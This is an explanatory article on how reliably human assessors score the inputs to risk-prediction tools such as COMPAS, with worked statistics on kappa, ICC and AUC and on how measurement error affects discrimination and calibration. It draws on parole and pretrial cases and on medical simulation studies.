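# Human-Scored Inputs to Algorithmic Decision Tools: How Reliably Assessors Score Them, and What Training Does for Prediction

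## How a person's judgement becomes a tool's prediction

Prisons, courts, hospitals and social services use decision tools that turn facts about a person into a score, and the score into a prediction, such as the chance that a prisoner will offend again after release or that a patient will have complications after surgery. A computer can look up some of those facts in a record. Others are human-scored inputs, whose values a person decides after an interview, a reading of the file or direct observation. That person is the assessor, or rater, and may be a probation officer, a nurse or an anaesthetist. Two assessors do not always enter the same values for the same case, and when they differ the tool can produce two different predictions for the same person. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different assessors give the same case the same score. It matters a good deal in criminal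 justice, where a score can affect how long someone stays in prison.

### Question 19

Glenn Rodríguez went to prison in New York for taking part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee was killed. When he came before the parole board in July 2016, he had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. The board denied him parole, partly because he had a high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk tool whose seller, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. Rodríguez had written to Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, who described his case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

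New York's version of COMPAS had two inputs about conduct in prison. One was the official disciplinary record. The other was question 19, which asked the evaluator, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The prison's rehabilitation coordinator had ticked "yes" for Rodríguez. Rodríguez could not see how much weight that answer carried, so he compared forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale after a reassessment in which only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no". Rodríguez also found men with violent incidents in the previous two years whose evaluators had ticked "no" and who had low misconduct scores.

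He complained, and in September 2016 a coordinator wrote to him that the answer should change and that the original assessment should not go to the next board. Nobody carried out a new assessment. In January 2017 the board saw the same score but approved his release, and he left prison in mid-May, according to Wexler's shorter account in The New York Times, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). That article reports that he could not persuade anyone to correct the error. It omits the coordinator's letter, but the error did go uncorrected.

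Nobody can say for certain how much the "yes" hurt his chance of parole. The fall from 8 to 1 is one prisoner's report of another prisoner's form, and outsiders cannot check it against the formula. A low risk score also does not guarantee release. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of New York parole denials and found low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest in 85 per cent of them. The sample was not representative and included only denials, but it does show that the board often refuses people whom the tool rates as low risk. Wexler's account gives good evidence only that an assessor gave an answer, a coordinator later agreed that it should be different, and the board cited the resulting score.

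"Error" may also be the wrong word for this case, although Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, call it a proven example of a data input error. What "appears" to be "notable" is a matter of opinion. One conscientious evaluator might look at the last ten years and tick "no", while another might look at all twenty-six and tick "yes". New York's *Senate Bill S1861* (2025), whose sponsors have introduced versions of it since the 2015–16 session, would let prisoners correct "verifiable factual mistakes" in their assessments before the board sees them. A wrong conviction count clearly qualifies, but a disputed opinion about whether someone's disciplinary issues are notable may not.

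### From case to decision

Outsiders have pieced together enough of COMPAS to follow a case through it. The assessor starts by gathering information. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, from the part of the US Justice Department that supports local agencies, lists 137 items, a required interview and about an hour's work. Some answers come from the person under assessment and others from the evaluator. The software then combines the items into subscales, such as history of violence, and adds the subscales up with weights. Rudin and colleagues give the developer's formula for the violence score, which in ordinary notation is:

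raw score = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocation and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The weights, w₁ to w₅, are secret. (Rudin and colleagues also found signs that age enters along a curve and not, as in this formula, along a straight line.)

The software converts the raw score, which can take any value, into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population. Cut points then convert that number into a level. For the scale that predicts failure to appear in court, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) sets low at 1–4, medium at 5–7 and high at 8–10. Both conversions distort the size of a disagreement between assessors. Where many people have nearly the same raw score, a small change in it can move someone past many of them, which may be how one answer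 moved a man from 8 to 1. A one-point difference changes the level between 7 and 8 but not between 8 and 9.

Staff may override the risk level before someone decides whether to release, detain or closely supervise the person. An override adds more human judgement to whatever went into the items. Hamilton (2020), in *Risk Assessment Tools in the Criminal Legal System*, a guide for defence lawyers, puts typical override rates at 10 to 15 per cent of cases, most of them upwards, and reports that overrides usually make a tool less accurate.

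Adding up the item scores doesn't require a person, which is probably why people think such tools are automatic. Northpointe (2011) describes COMPAS as "web-based", but that doesn't tell a reader where the answers come from. *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a 2017 policy brief from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, warns against this confusion. A tool is hand-scored if staff gather the information, decide what it means for each item and enter a value, even if software calculates the total. According to the brief, nearly all correctional tools then in use were hand-scored, including the Ohio Risk Assessment System and the widely used Level of Service family.

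### Where assessors part company

Two officers assessing the same man on the same day may start with different information. One may read the court file while the other relies on the interview, or only one may get him to talk. Hamilton notes that people with bad experiences of authority, especially members of minorities, may seem uncooperative in an interview, and that an assessor may score them differently as a result.

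Assessors with identical information may still read an item's definition differently. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a Canadian tool for predicting violence, has an item for "elementary school maladjustment", and assessors may disagree about whether truancy or a single suspension counts. Developers write codebooks to settle such questions, but Hamilton finds that the codebooks vary a lot in length and detail.

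The officers can also agree on the facts and the definition but disagree about whether the facts meet the definition. Question 19 requires this kind of judgement, as do items about remorse, empathy and attitudes to authority, for which the assessor has to turn an impression into a number.

Finally, data entry can introduce errors. If 1 per cent of entries were wrong and errors were independent, about three in four 137-item forms would contain at least one wrong entry, and about four in ten would contain two or more. This is a little lower than Rudin and colleagues suggest. They write that the same error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form with more than a hundred questions. Short forms can contain entry errors too.

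San Francisco's pretrial service used nine questions to score defendants. In July 2017 its staff scored a man held on firearms charges, and the form wrongly recorded that he had never served a sentence. He had served three months in San Mateo for violating probation on a felony burglary conviction. A judge released him with conditions. Five days later Ed French was killed at Twin Peaks, and prosecutors charged the released man and one other person. ABC7 News reported that the head of the service later wrote to the judges that staff would not have recommended release if the answer had been correct.

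Accounts differ on how this mistake happened. ABC7 News reports that the man himself answered "no", which would mean the staff failed to check what he told them. Rudin and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case as a typing mistake. An agency that wanted to prevent a repeat would need to know which it was, since better typing would not fix a failure to check answers.

### Checkable items and interpretive ones

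Age and number of convictions are objective items. They are usually on record, and two careful people with the same record should enter the same value. Items about attitudes and companions are interpretive, because the assessor has to judge what value to enter. The Bureau of Justice Assistance gives antisocial personality traits as an example of a factor that lowers reliability because it leaves room for interpretation.

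Practitioners more often sort items into static ones, which no effort or treatment can change, and dynamic ones, which can change. According to CSG Justice Center (2020), a policy body that advises American states, the older statistical tools were based on sex, age and criminal history. Later ones, such as the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), added potentially dynamic items like attitude and substance use, so that a score might reflect a change in the person. Both static and dynamic items can be either objective or interpretive. For example, school maladjustment is static but takes interpretation to score, whereas employment is dynamic and can be confirmed with a payslip.

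Some items that look like counts require judgement. Livingston County's *Interview Questions*, a form from upstate New York, asks "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?", with the options none, few, half and most. To answer, the person has to decide who is a friend, know their friends' histories and be willing to disclose them to an officer. The officer may then have to decide whether to believe the answer. If the person mentions two arrested friends out of five, the answer could be scored as "few" or "half".

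Whether the tools should include such items is disputed. In *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, Karp (2023) reviews the questionnaires, score sheets and reports of several widely used instruments and argues that scoring people on their beliefs, friends and family is empirically unsound and raises constitutional problems under the First and Fourteenth Amendments. The case for keeping the items is that they may improve prediction and that, unlike a conviction record, they cover things an agency can try to change.

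Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque, whose 2017 research the Bureau's brief presents, suggest replacing items that require interpretation with facts that can be checked. Instead of judging whether a prisoner is a "social isolate", an assessor would record whether he has had any visits. Instead of asking about friends' criminal records, the assessor would record whether the prison has identified him as an active gang member. This would certainly raise agreement between assessors, but the substitutes measure different things. A man whose family lives four hundred miles away and cannot afford the bus fare gets no visits, yet he may not be isolated. Whether the substitution is worth making depends on how well each version predicts, which has to be tested on data.

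### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, also known as observed agreement. Take two assessors who each label every case high or low risk:

observed agreement = (cases both call high + cases both call low) / all cases

The trouble is that assessors who guessed would sometimes agree too. If both call nearly everyone low risk, they will agree nearly all the time without having looked at anybody. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. First work out the agreement to expect by chance, from how often each assessor uses each label:

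chance agreement = (share the first calls high × share the second calls high) + (share the first calls low × share the second calls low)

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose two assessors rate the same 100 cases. Both say "high" in 10 and "low" in 80, and they disagree on the other 10, with each assessor calling 5 of those high. They agree in 90 per cent of cases. Each has used "high" 15 times and "low" 85 times, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If only the mix of cases changes, so that both say "high" in 45 and "low" in 45, agreement is still 90 per cent, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80.

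| | Few high-risk cases | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both say high | 10 | 45 |
| Both say low | 80 | 45 |
| Only one says high | 10 (5 each) | 10 (5 each) |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.745 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. Räz (2024), in *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset*, describes kappa as underestimating reliability when one label is much commoner than the other, and uses a remedy from the statistician Ted Byrt and colleagues, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK):

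prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1

This measure gives 0.80 for both sets of cases. As Räz points out, it is only observed agreement, rescaled. It removes the effect of the mix of cases by leaving the mix out of the calculation.

Whether that counts as a correction depends on what one wants to know. In the set with few high-risk cases, at least one assessor rates 20 people "high", and both do so for only 10 of them. In the even mix, at least one rates 55 people "high", and both do so for 45. In the first set, then, a person rated "high" by one assessor is much less likely to get the same rating from another, and kappa reflects this. A parole applicant would care about that difference, but an administrator who wants to know how often two officers' ratings match could reasonably prefer the adjusted figure. Studies should report the table of counts so that readers can work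 out either figure.

Kappa's second weakness is that it can rise slightly when one assessor is harsher than the other. If all 10 disagreements in the first set ran the same way, one assessor would rate 10 people high risk and the other 20, but kappa would increase from 0.608 to 0.615.

For scores on a longer scale the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

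ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + leftover error)

This version measures absolute agreement, which requires the assessors to give the same number. A less strict version measures consistency. It leaves the variance between raters out of the denominator, so the assessors need only put people in the same order with the same gaps between them.

Suppose one officer scores five people 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26, and a stricter colleague gives each of them 4 points more. The ICC for consistency is 1. For absolute agreement, the variance between cases is 40 and the variance between raters is 8, so the ICC is 40/48, or 0.83. If "high risk" begins at 20, the person in the middle is high risk according to the stricter officer but not the other. Räz chooses absolute agreement because agencies apply thresholds to the score itself, without adjusting for how strict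 the assessor was. A study that reports an ICC without naming the version may hide this kind of disagreement.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance repeats a common rule of thumb that an ICC of 0.75 or more is "excellent", though Duwe and Rocque have proposed much stricter thresholds for risk tools. The officers in the example have an ICC well above 0.75 and still sort one person in five differently.

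Nobody has published any of these figures for COMPAS. Räz found one study in which researchers repeated the assessment with the same people, but no inter-rater study, although the developers had written that two were planned. So there is no published figure for how often two coordinators would answer question 19 differently for the same prisoner. Such gaps are common. Räz cites a survey by Sarah Desmarais and colleagues in which two of 53 publications on American risk tools reported inter-rater reliability.

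### Agreement and accuracy

Agencies adopt these tools in order to predict, and two statistics describe how well they do it. The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination, the tool's ability to rank people. Pick at random one person who went on to reoffend and one who did not:

AUC = probability that the reoffender has the higher score + half the probability of a tie

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The Bureau's brief describes a convention that labels 0.70 to 0.79 "fair" and 0.80 to 0.89 "good".

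Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a tool assigns a 30 per cent risk to a group of people, about 30 in every 100 of them should reoffend. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. For example, adding 4 points to everybody's score raises every predicted rate but doesn't change the order of people, and therefore doesn't change the AUC.

Agencies usually read the predicted rate off a table that the developers built from past cases. For example, Hamilton reports that in the original sample for Static-99, a tool for men with sexual offences, 33 per cent of those who scored 5 committed another sexual offence within five years. The table holds for a new case only if today's assessors score in the same way as the original assessors. If they now score one point higher, a man who would once have scored 4 scores 5, and the table will tend to overstate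 his risk.

Disagreement between assessors harms prediction, mainly because random scoring error blurs the ranking and pulls the AUC towards 0.5. But assessors can agree and still produce a poor prediction. If two members of the San Francisco staff had both taken the answer "no" at face value, they would have agreed and both been wrong. Wexler makes a related point about the disciplinary record, the supposedly objective input beside question 19. If guards single out certain prisoners for punishment, the record will contain that bias, and every evaluator who copies it correctly will enter the same slanted number. Assessors can also agree on a true value that has no bearing on the outcome. Any two officers who measure a prisoner's height will agree, so a risk tool built on height would have a kappa near 1 but presumably an AUC near 0.5.

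Comparing assessors with one another cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Finding one requires an outside check, such as a court record or a score that experts have agreed on for a practice case.

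## What measurement theory and simulation predict

Scoring errors can damage a tool's ranking of people, its calibration, or both. Medical statisticians have studied this most closely, because hospitals often use prediction models built elsewhere, with other instruments and staff. Their mathematics applies to a probation officer's scores as well as to blood test results. Researchers can use it to calculate the effects of errors of a given size, but they need fieldwork to find out how large assessors' errors are.

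### Shift, slope and noise

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe scoring error with a model that other branches of statistics had long used:

recorded score = shift + (slope × true score) + noise

The noise varies from one scoring to the next and averages zero. One medical example compares a patient's weight on a scale with the weight the patient reports. No instrument measures attitudes to authority directly, so the closest thing to a true score for such an item is the score experts would agree on after applying the manual.

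Error is random if the shift is 0 and the slope is 1, so that only noise remains. An officer makes random errors if they would give the same man 17 today and 19 next week for no particular reason.

Error is systematic if the shift is not 0 or the slope is not 1, and the shift and slope are the same for people who later have the outcome and people who don't. A strict officer who adds two points to everybody has a shift of 2. An officer who avoids the ends of the scale, and so marks low-risk people up and high-risk people down, has a slope below 1. Self-reported weight often has a slope below 1 too, because heavier people tend to understate their weight by more.

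Error is differential if the shift, the slope or the amount of noise depends on the outcome. This can easily happen when researchers score old files and can see who was rearrested. It can also happen before the outcome occurs. Luijken and colleagues point out that once doctors know which measurements a model uses, they may take them more carefully in patients they already suspect have the disease. Similarly, an officer who suspects that someone will reoffend may search harder for old convictions.

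### What noise does to the ranking

Suppose that the scores of people who reoffend and of people who don't both follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation. Let d be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Pick one person from each group at random and subtract the non-reoffender's score from the reoffender's. The difference has an average of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

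AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d of about 0.95.

Now add random error. The two averages stay where they were, but the scores in each group spread out. Let ρ be the within-group reliability:

ρ = true variance within a group / (true variance within a group + noise variance)

The standard deviation grows by a factor of 1/√ρ. The distance between the averages, measured in the new and larger standard deviations, therefore shrinks from d to d√ρ:

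AUC with noise = Φ(d√ρ / √2)

| AUC with perfect scoring | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

These losses are probably smaller than most people would guess. With ρ at 0.6, two-fifths of the variation within each group is error, yet a tool that could have reached 0.75 still reaches 0.70. This is because noise mostly reorders people whose true scores are close together. The table also shows that a good tool loses more from poor scoring than a weak one.

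The ICC that reliability studies report is slightly higher than the ρ in these formulas, because it also includes the difference between the two groups as real variation. The distinction rarely matters much. If 30 per cent of people reoffend and the true AUC is 0.75, an ICC of 0.75 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.72, and the AUC with noise rounds to 0.72 using either value.

Medical researchers use the same formula in reverse to estimate how well a noisy test would perform if it were measured perfectly. *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error* (Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu, 2015) extends the formula to scores that don't follow a normal distribution and applies it to a urine marker of painkiller use in 1,209 Swiss women. The marker had an observed AUC of 0.589 for detecting poor kidney function. Repeat samples gave ICCs of only 0.65 in the women with poor function and 0.50 in the others. Even so,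 correcting for this noise raised the AUC only to 0.618 (confidence interval 0.549 to 0.684), so the marker was still a weak predictor.

The formula puts a rough ceiling on how much an agency can gain from training. For a tool whose AUC could reach 0.75 at best, raising ρ from 0.6 to 0.9, a large improvement in scoring, would lift the AUC from 0.70 to 0.74. A gain of that size is hard to detect, because a study that follows 100 reoffenders and 100 others can estimate an AUC near 0.72 only to within about 0.07 either way.

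Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern by simulation in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*. They added error to height and weight in a model that predicts diabetes from body mass index (BMI), using data from a survey of people in Ontario. As long as the ICCs of both measurements were above 0.8, the AUC fell by less than 0.02. Under the heaviest error they tried, it fell from 0.72 to 0.63 in women and from 0.69 to 0.55 in men, which is barely better than chance. So moderate error does little harm, but a tool with few inputs can lose nearly all its predictive power when scoring is very poor.

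Systematic error, such as adding 2 to every score or halving every score, does not by itself change how people are ranked. But a low slope makes the ranking less accurate when scores also contain noise, because it shrinks the real differences between people while the noise stays the same size. For example, a tool whose AUC would be 0.75 with perfect scoring has an AUC of 0.72 when ρ is 0.75. If assessors begin to score everyone closer to the middle, so that the slope falls to 0.5, ρ drops to 0.43 and the AUC to 0.67.

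Differential error can raise or lower the AUC, and an increase is more misleading. Suppose the true AUC is 0.75 and scores have a standard deviation of 8 points both among people who were rearrested and among those who were not. Researchers who score old files and know who was rearrested unintentionally give those people an average of 2 extra points, which raises the AUC in their study to 0.80. Officers who score new cases cannot know the outcome, so their AUC will not include the extra 0.05.

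### Strict and lenient assessors

A constant shift in scores leaves the ranking unchanged only if all assessors share the same shift, and usually each assessor has their own. Eckes studied the raters of TestDaF, an examination in German as a foreign language, and found that they differed strongly in severity but were each fairly consistent overall. A candidate's mark therefore depended partly on the rater, though any one rater's marks put the candidates in a sensible order.

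In a hypothetical example, half of the people scored with a risk tool reoffend. Correct scores average 21.8 for the reoffenders and 14.2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group, so the AUC is 0.75. The cases are split at random between two officers. One scores everyone correctly, and the other gives everyone 4 points too many. Within each officer's caseload, the AUC is still 0.75.

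When the agency pools the two caseloads, it compares some people who got the extra 4 points with others who didn't. The gap between the officers acts like noise and lowers the pooled AUC to 0.74, a drop that an analyst looking only at the AUC would hardly notice.

The effect on individuals is much larger. If "high risk" begins at 20, the strict officer rates everyone with a true score from 16 to just under 20 as high risk, and the other officer does not. That group is about 18 in every 100 people. Their label, and perhaps their release or level of supervision, depends on which officer scores them. This is one reason a respectable AUC is poor evidence that an agency treats like cases alike.

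These results assume that the agency assigns cases at random, and agencies often don't. Suppose the strict officer runs a specialist unit that receives 70 per cent of the people who will reoffend and 30 per cent of the rest. The pooled AUC is then 0.79, higher than either officer achieves alone, because the extra 4 points indicate which unit the case was sent to. If the lenient officer runs that unit instead, the pooled AUC is 0.70. The way cases are assigned can therefore make the tool look better or worse than it is, even if both officers score as they did before.

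Such differences also occur on items that need no subtle judgement. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. One item was whether the patient used hormonal therapy. After allowing for tumour type, about 20 per cent of the variation in the answers came from differences between clinicians. Some clinicians recorded almost no users, while others recorded about one patient in five as a user. A later survey found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

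### Errors in items and errors in totals

Most tools add up many items, and the total can be a good deal more reliable than its parts. Take k items whose errors all have the same variance, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two items:

noise variance of the total = k × (noise variance of one item) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the noise variance of the total is k times that of one item. An officer who scores one item a point too high is as likely as not to score another a point too low, and the two errors cancel. True scores tend to rise and fall together, because people with many past convictions also tend to have unstable work and friends in trouble with the law, so the variance of the total true score grows faster than k.

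Suppose a tool has ten items, each with a reliability of only 0.5, and the true scores of any two items have a correlation of 0.3. The reliability of the total depends heavily on r:

| Correlation between item errors | Reliability of the total | AUC, if perfect scoring gives 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

In the last row, the errors correlate across items as strongly as the true scores do, so the sum of ten items is no more reliable than a single item.

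Errors can be correlated across items for ordinary reasons. An officer who finds a man rude may score him as higher risk on remorse, empathy and attitudes, which psychologists call a halo effect. An officer who never obtained the court file may get every criminal history item wrong in the same direction, and a strict officer is strict on most items. A reliability study that reports only item-by-item agreement cannot distinguish an agency in the first row from one in the last, so it has to report agreement on the total as well. High agreement on the total can also hide poorly scored items whose errors happen to cancel, which matters if staff use those items to choose treatment.

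Errors are also less likely to cancel when one item carries much of the weight, as question 19 may have done in Rodríguez's misconduct score, because the other items can do little to offset an error in it. Formulas that multiply or divide can produce a score less reliable than its inputs. BMI is weight divided by the square of height, and when Rosella and colleagues set the ICC of both measurements at 0.8 in women, the spread of the resulting BMI values implied a reliability of only about 0.74.

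This complicates the popular remedy of using shorter tools. Räz thinks it very likely that models with few inputs would be more reliable, because they offer fewer opportunities for mistakes. But with fewer inputs, a mistake in any one of them matters more. A tool with two items that a clerk can look up would probably be more reliable than one with fifty items that need an interview. If both tools use items that require interpretation, the longer one could well be more reliable.

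### Calibration when scoring changes

Noise has a different effect on predicted probabilities, and that effect depends mainly on whether the scoring has changed since the developers built the tool.

If scores are normally distributed with equal variance among people who reoffend and people who don't, the log odds of reoffending (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it doesn't) rise linearly with the score. The slope is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the variance within a group. Noise doesn't change the difference but multiplies the variance by 1/ρ, so the slope for noisy scores is ρ times the slope for noise-free scores. The slope is shallower because a high score is weaker evidence of high risk when part of it is likely to be error.

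To check a model, statisticians take the log odds that it predicts, compare them with what happened, and calculate a calibration slope. A slope of 1 is right. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Above 1, they are too timid and sit too close to the average. The formula follows from the two lines:

calibration slope = steepness of the line that fits today's scores / steepness of the line in the model

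Take a ρ of 0.6 for the noisy scores, suppose that half the people reoffend, and consider one high recorded score and one equally low one:

| Developers built the tool on | Staff use it on | Calibration slope | High score: predicted and actual rate | Low score: predicted and actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean scores | noisy scores | ρ = 0.6 | 82%, 71% | 18%, 29% |
| noisy scores | equally noisy scores | 1 | 71%, 71% | 29%, 29% |
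| noisy scores | clean scores | 1/ρ = 1.67 | 71%, 82% | 29%, 18% |

As the middle row shows, a tool with poor inputs can still give well-calibrated probabilities, provided that the inputs are equally poor in the development sample and in the setting where the tool is used. Luijken and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that measurement error does not affect calibration. That finding is correct for the sample on which researchers fit the model, but it doesn't carry over to a new setting where people measure differently.

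For the same reason, correcting a model for measurement error can make its predictions worse. Statisticians can estimate how steep the line relating scores to outcomes would be if the scores had no error, which is useful for studying causes. But an agency that will keep using noisy scores needs the flatter line fitted to those scores. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) criticises earlier work for building models on data with errors and then making predictions for cases without any, and offers a method for cases that have the same errors as the original data.

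Luijken and colleagues tested the theory in 432 simulated scenarios. In each, they generated 2,000 cases to build a model and 2,000 to check it, about half of them with the outcome, and repeated the check 10,000 times. In the single-input model, the true score had a standard deviation of 1 and would have given an AUC of about 0.80 if measured without error. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2. The table gives average results for a shift of 0 and a slope of 1 in the error model. Its last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better.

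| Scoring in use, compared with scoring at building | AUC at building | AUC in use | Calibration slope | Brier score, building and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 | 0.204, 0.257 |
| Equally noisy | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.217, 0.218 |
| Cleaner | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 | 0.230, 0.220 |

The simple formulas reproduce these figures almost exactly. For the three noise levels, ρ is about 0.75, 0.43 and 0.16. In the "noisier" row, this gives an average AUC of 0.745 when the tool is built and 0.655 when it is used, with an average calibration slope of 0.38. In the "cleaner" row, the average slope is 3.09. This agreement is reassuring because the simulated groups were not perfectly normal. The scenarios were harsh, though. At a noise level of 2, four-fifths of the variation in recorded scores is error, so a slope of 3 is an extreme case.

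A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation left the AUC unchanged to three decimal places but made the predictions too high. With equal noise in both settings, a prediction of 50 per cent corresponded to an actual rate of about 46 per cent. When scoring in use was noisier and the error model's slope also fell to 0.5, the AUC dropped to 0.59 and the calibration slope to 0.25. Models with two inputs deteriorated less if staff scored one of them the same way in both settings, which supports keeping some items that anyone can look up.

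Differential error led to poor calibration in every scenario where it was present only when the model was built or only when it was in use. In one scenario, people who went on to have the outcome had noisier scores when the model was built, but not when it was in use. The AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.707, and the calibration slope was 1.86.

Random error can also change the average prediction when the outcome is rare, an effect that doesn't appear in simulations where half the cases have the outcome. In Rosella and colleagues' data, about 9 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women developed diabetes within ten years. Random error raised the average predicted risk by as much as 0.99 percentage points in men, or 90 extra predicted cases among 9,177, which the researchers had not expected. At low risks the curve from score to probability bends upwards, so scoring someone too high raises the predicted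 risk more than scoring them too low by the same amount lowers it. A tool for a rare event such as a violent offence will therefore probably overpredict slightly if its users score with more random error than its developers did.

### When better scoring makes predictions worse

As the "cleaner" row shows, improving scoring can worsen a tool's calibration. Suppose a tool's developers used ordinary staff scores with a ρ of 0.6, and an agency's training then raises ρ to 0.9. The ranking improves, and the AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.74 in the example above. But the calibration slope is now 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. People whom the tool puts at 71 per cent reoffend at about 79 per cent, and people whom it puts at 29 per cent reoffend at about 21 per cent. Van Calster and colleagues note more generally that a model may perform worse when measurement is stricter than it was in development.

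Better scoring also changes how many people cross a cut-off. Noise gives some people with middling true scores extreme observed scores, and reducing it moves them back towards the middle. If the reliability of scores across all cases rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the share above a fixed cut-off, set one standard deviation above the average under the old scoring, falls from about 16 per cent to about 11 per cent. An administrator might mistake this for a fall in risk or for more lenient scoring, though nobody's risk has changed.

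Scoring is still worth improving. In the simulations, cleaner scoring slightly improved the Brier score, which reflects both ranking and calibration, from 0.230 to 0.220, despite a calibration slope of 3.11. But it would be a mistake to retrain everyone and keep the old table that turns scores into rates. The agency can correct the probabilities by refitting that table, although it has to wait for outcomes first.

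The opposite mismatch, in which scores are more reliable in development than in use, may be more common, because research teams tend to have a protocol, time and a few experienced raters. Luijken and colleagues give the example of a medical scan that one specialist reads for a study and a varying team reads in ordinary practice. A tool built on the specialist's readings gives predictions that are too extreme when the team uses it. Luijken and colleagues conclude that developers should collect data the way the eventual users will, rather than reduce measurement error to a minimum.

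Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, looked for these effects in data from real patients. Their three datasets covered 5,914 women with an ovarian mass, 19,866 people with bowel cancer, and 75 women in early pregnancy. In each of nine examples, they built a model on one version of an input and applied it to another version, then swapped the two.

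One model's inputs included a subjective score from 1 to 4 for blood flow in a tumour. When the model, built on the full scale, was applied to scores from hypothetical doctors who used only 1 and 4, its AUC fell by less than 0.01, but its calibration slope was 0.85. Another model used family history of bowel cancer. When the new data counted only parents, siblings and children, and not second-degree relatives, the AUC again fell by less than 0.01, but the model systematically underestimated risk. Both results fit the theory well, as changing one input among several barely affects the ranking but noticeably shifts the probabilities.

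The largest effects came from swapping blood and urine tests of a pregnancy hormone. The calibration slope was 0.50 in one direction and 1.67 in the other, and the AUC changed by 0.08 with either swap. In these real data, replacing the urine test with the better blood test raised the AUC but lowered overall accuracy. These estimates are very uncertain because the data covered only 75 women, and the confidence interval for the slope of 1.67 runs from 0.83 to 3.47.

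An agency can estimate how much mismatched scoring will harm a tool's predictions before it puts the tool into use. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) first extended the simulations to models that predict when an event will happen. Over 162 scenarios, the AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, compared with 0.74 when scoring was the same in development and use. The ratio of observed to expected survival, which should be 1, ranged from 0.89 to 1.19. In the worst scenarios, the model predicted less well than assigning everyone the average risk.

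They then proposed a check in seven steps. The researcher states exactly what the tool should predict, reports whether inputs will be measured differently in use, and picks the input most likely to differ. The researcher then specifies a shift, slope and noise for that input, finds plausible values for them in published studies, simulates scores with those values, and reports how much the predictions change. They illustrated the check with a diabetes model that would use self-reported instead of measured BMI. The AUC hardly changed, but in extreme cases the predicted risks were about 1.5 times too high. They judged that this would probably not change anyone's treatment because the average risk was only about 1 per cent.

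For a risk tool in a prison or court, the same check would need estimates of the shift, slope and noise in working assessors' scores. An agency could get these by having two people score each case in a sample of real cases, and having experts score some of them too. Estimating the errors one input at a time, as in the diabetes example, would miss halo effects, so it is probably better to start with the total score.

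The problem also affects models that take their inputs from hospital records, where when and how often staff take a measurement can carry information in addition to the measured value. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) concludes that a model may work on new patients but not under new measurement practices, and that tests in new hospitals should check both.

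### The same noise in two groups

The error considered so far affects everyone alike, but it can still have different consequences for different people, as Räz found in a simulation with data from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had compiled the data to investigate COMPAS. Räz used records of 6,167 defendants (4,067 non-White and 2,100 White), which included their age, sex, type of charge, juvenile offences, prior offences, and whether police arrested them again within two years.

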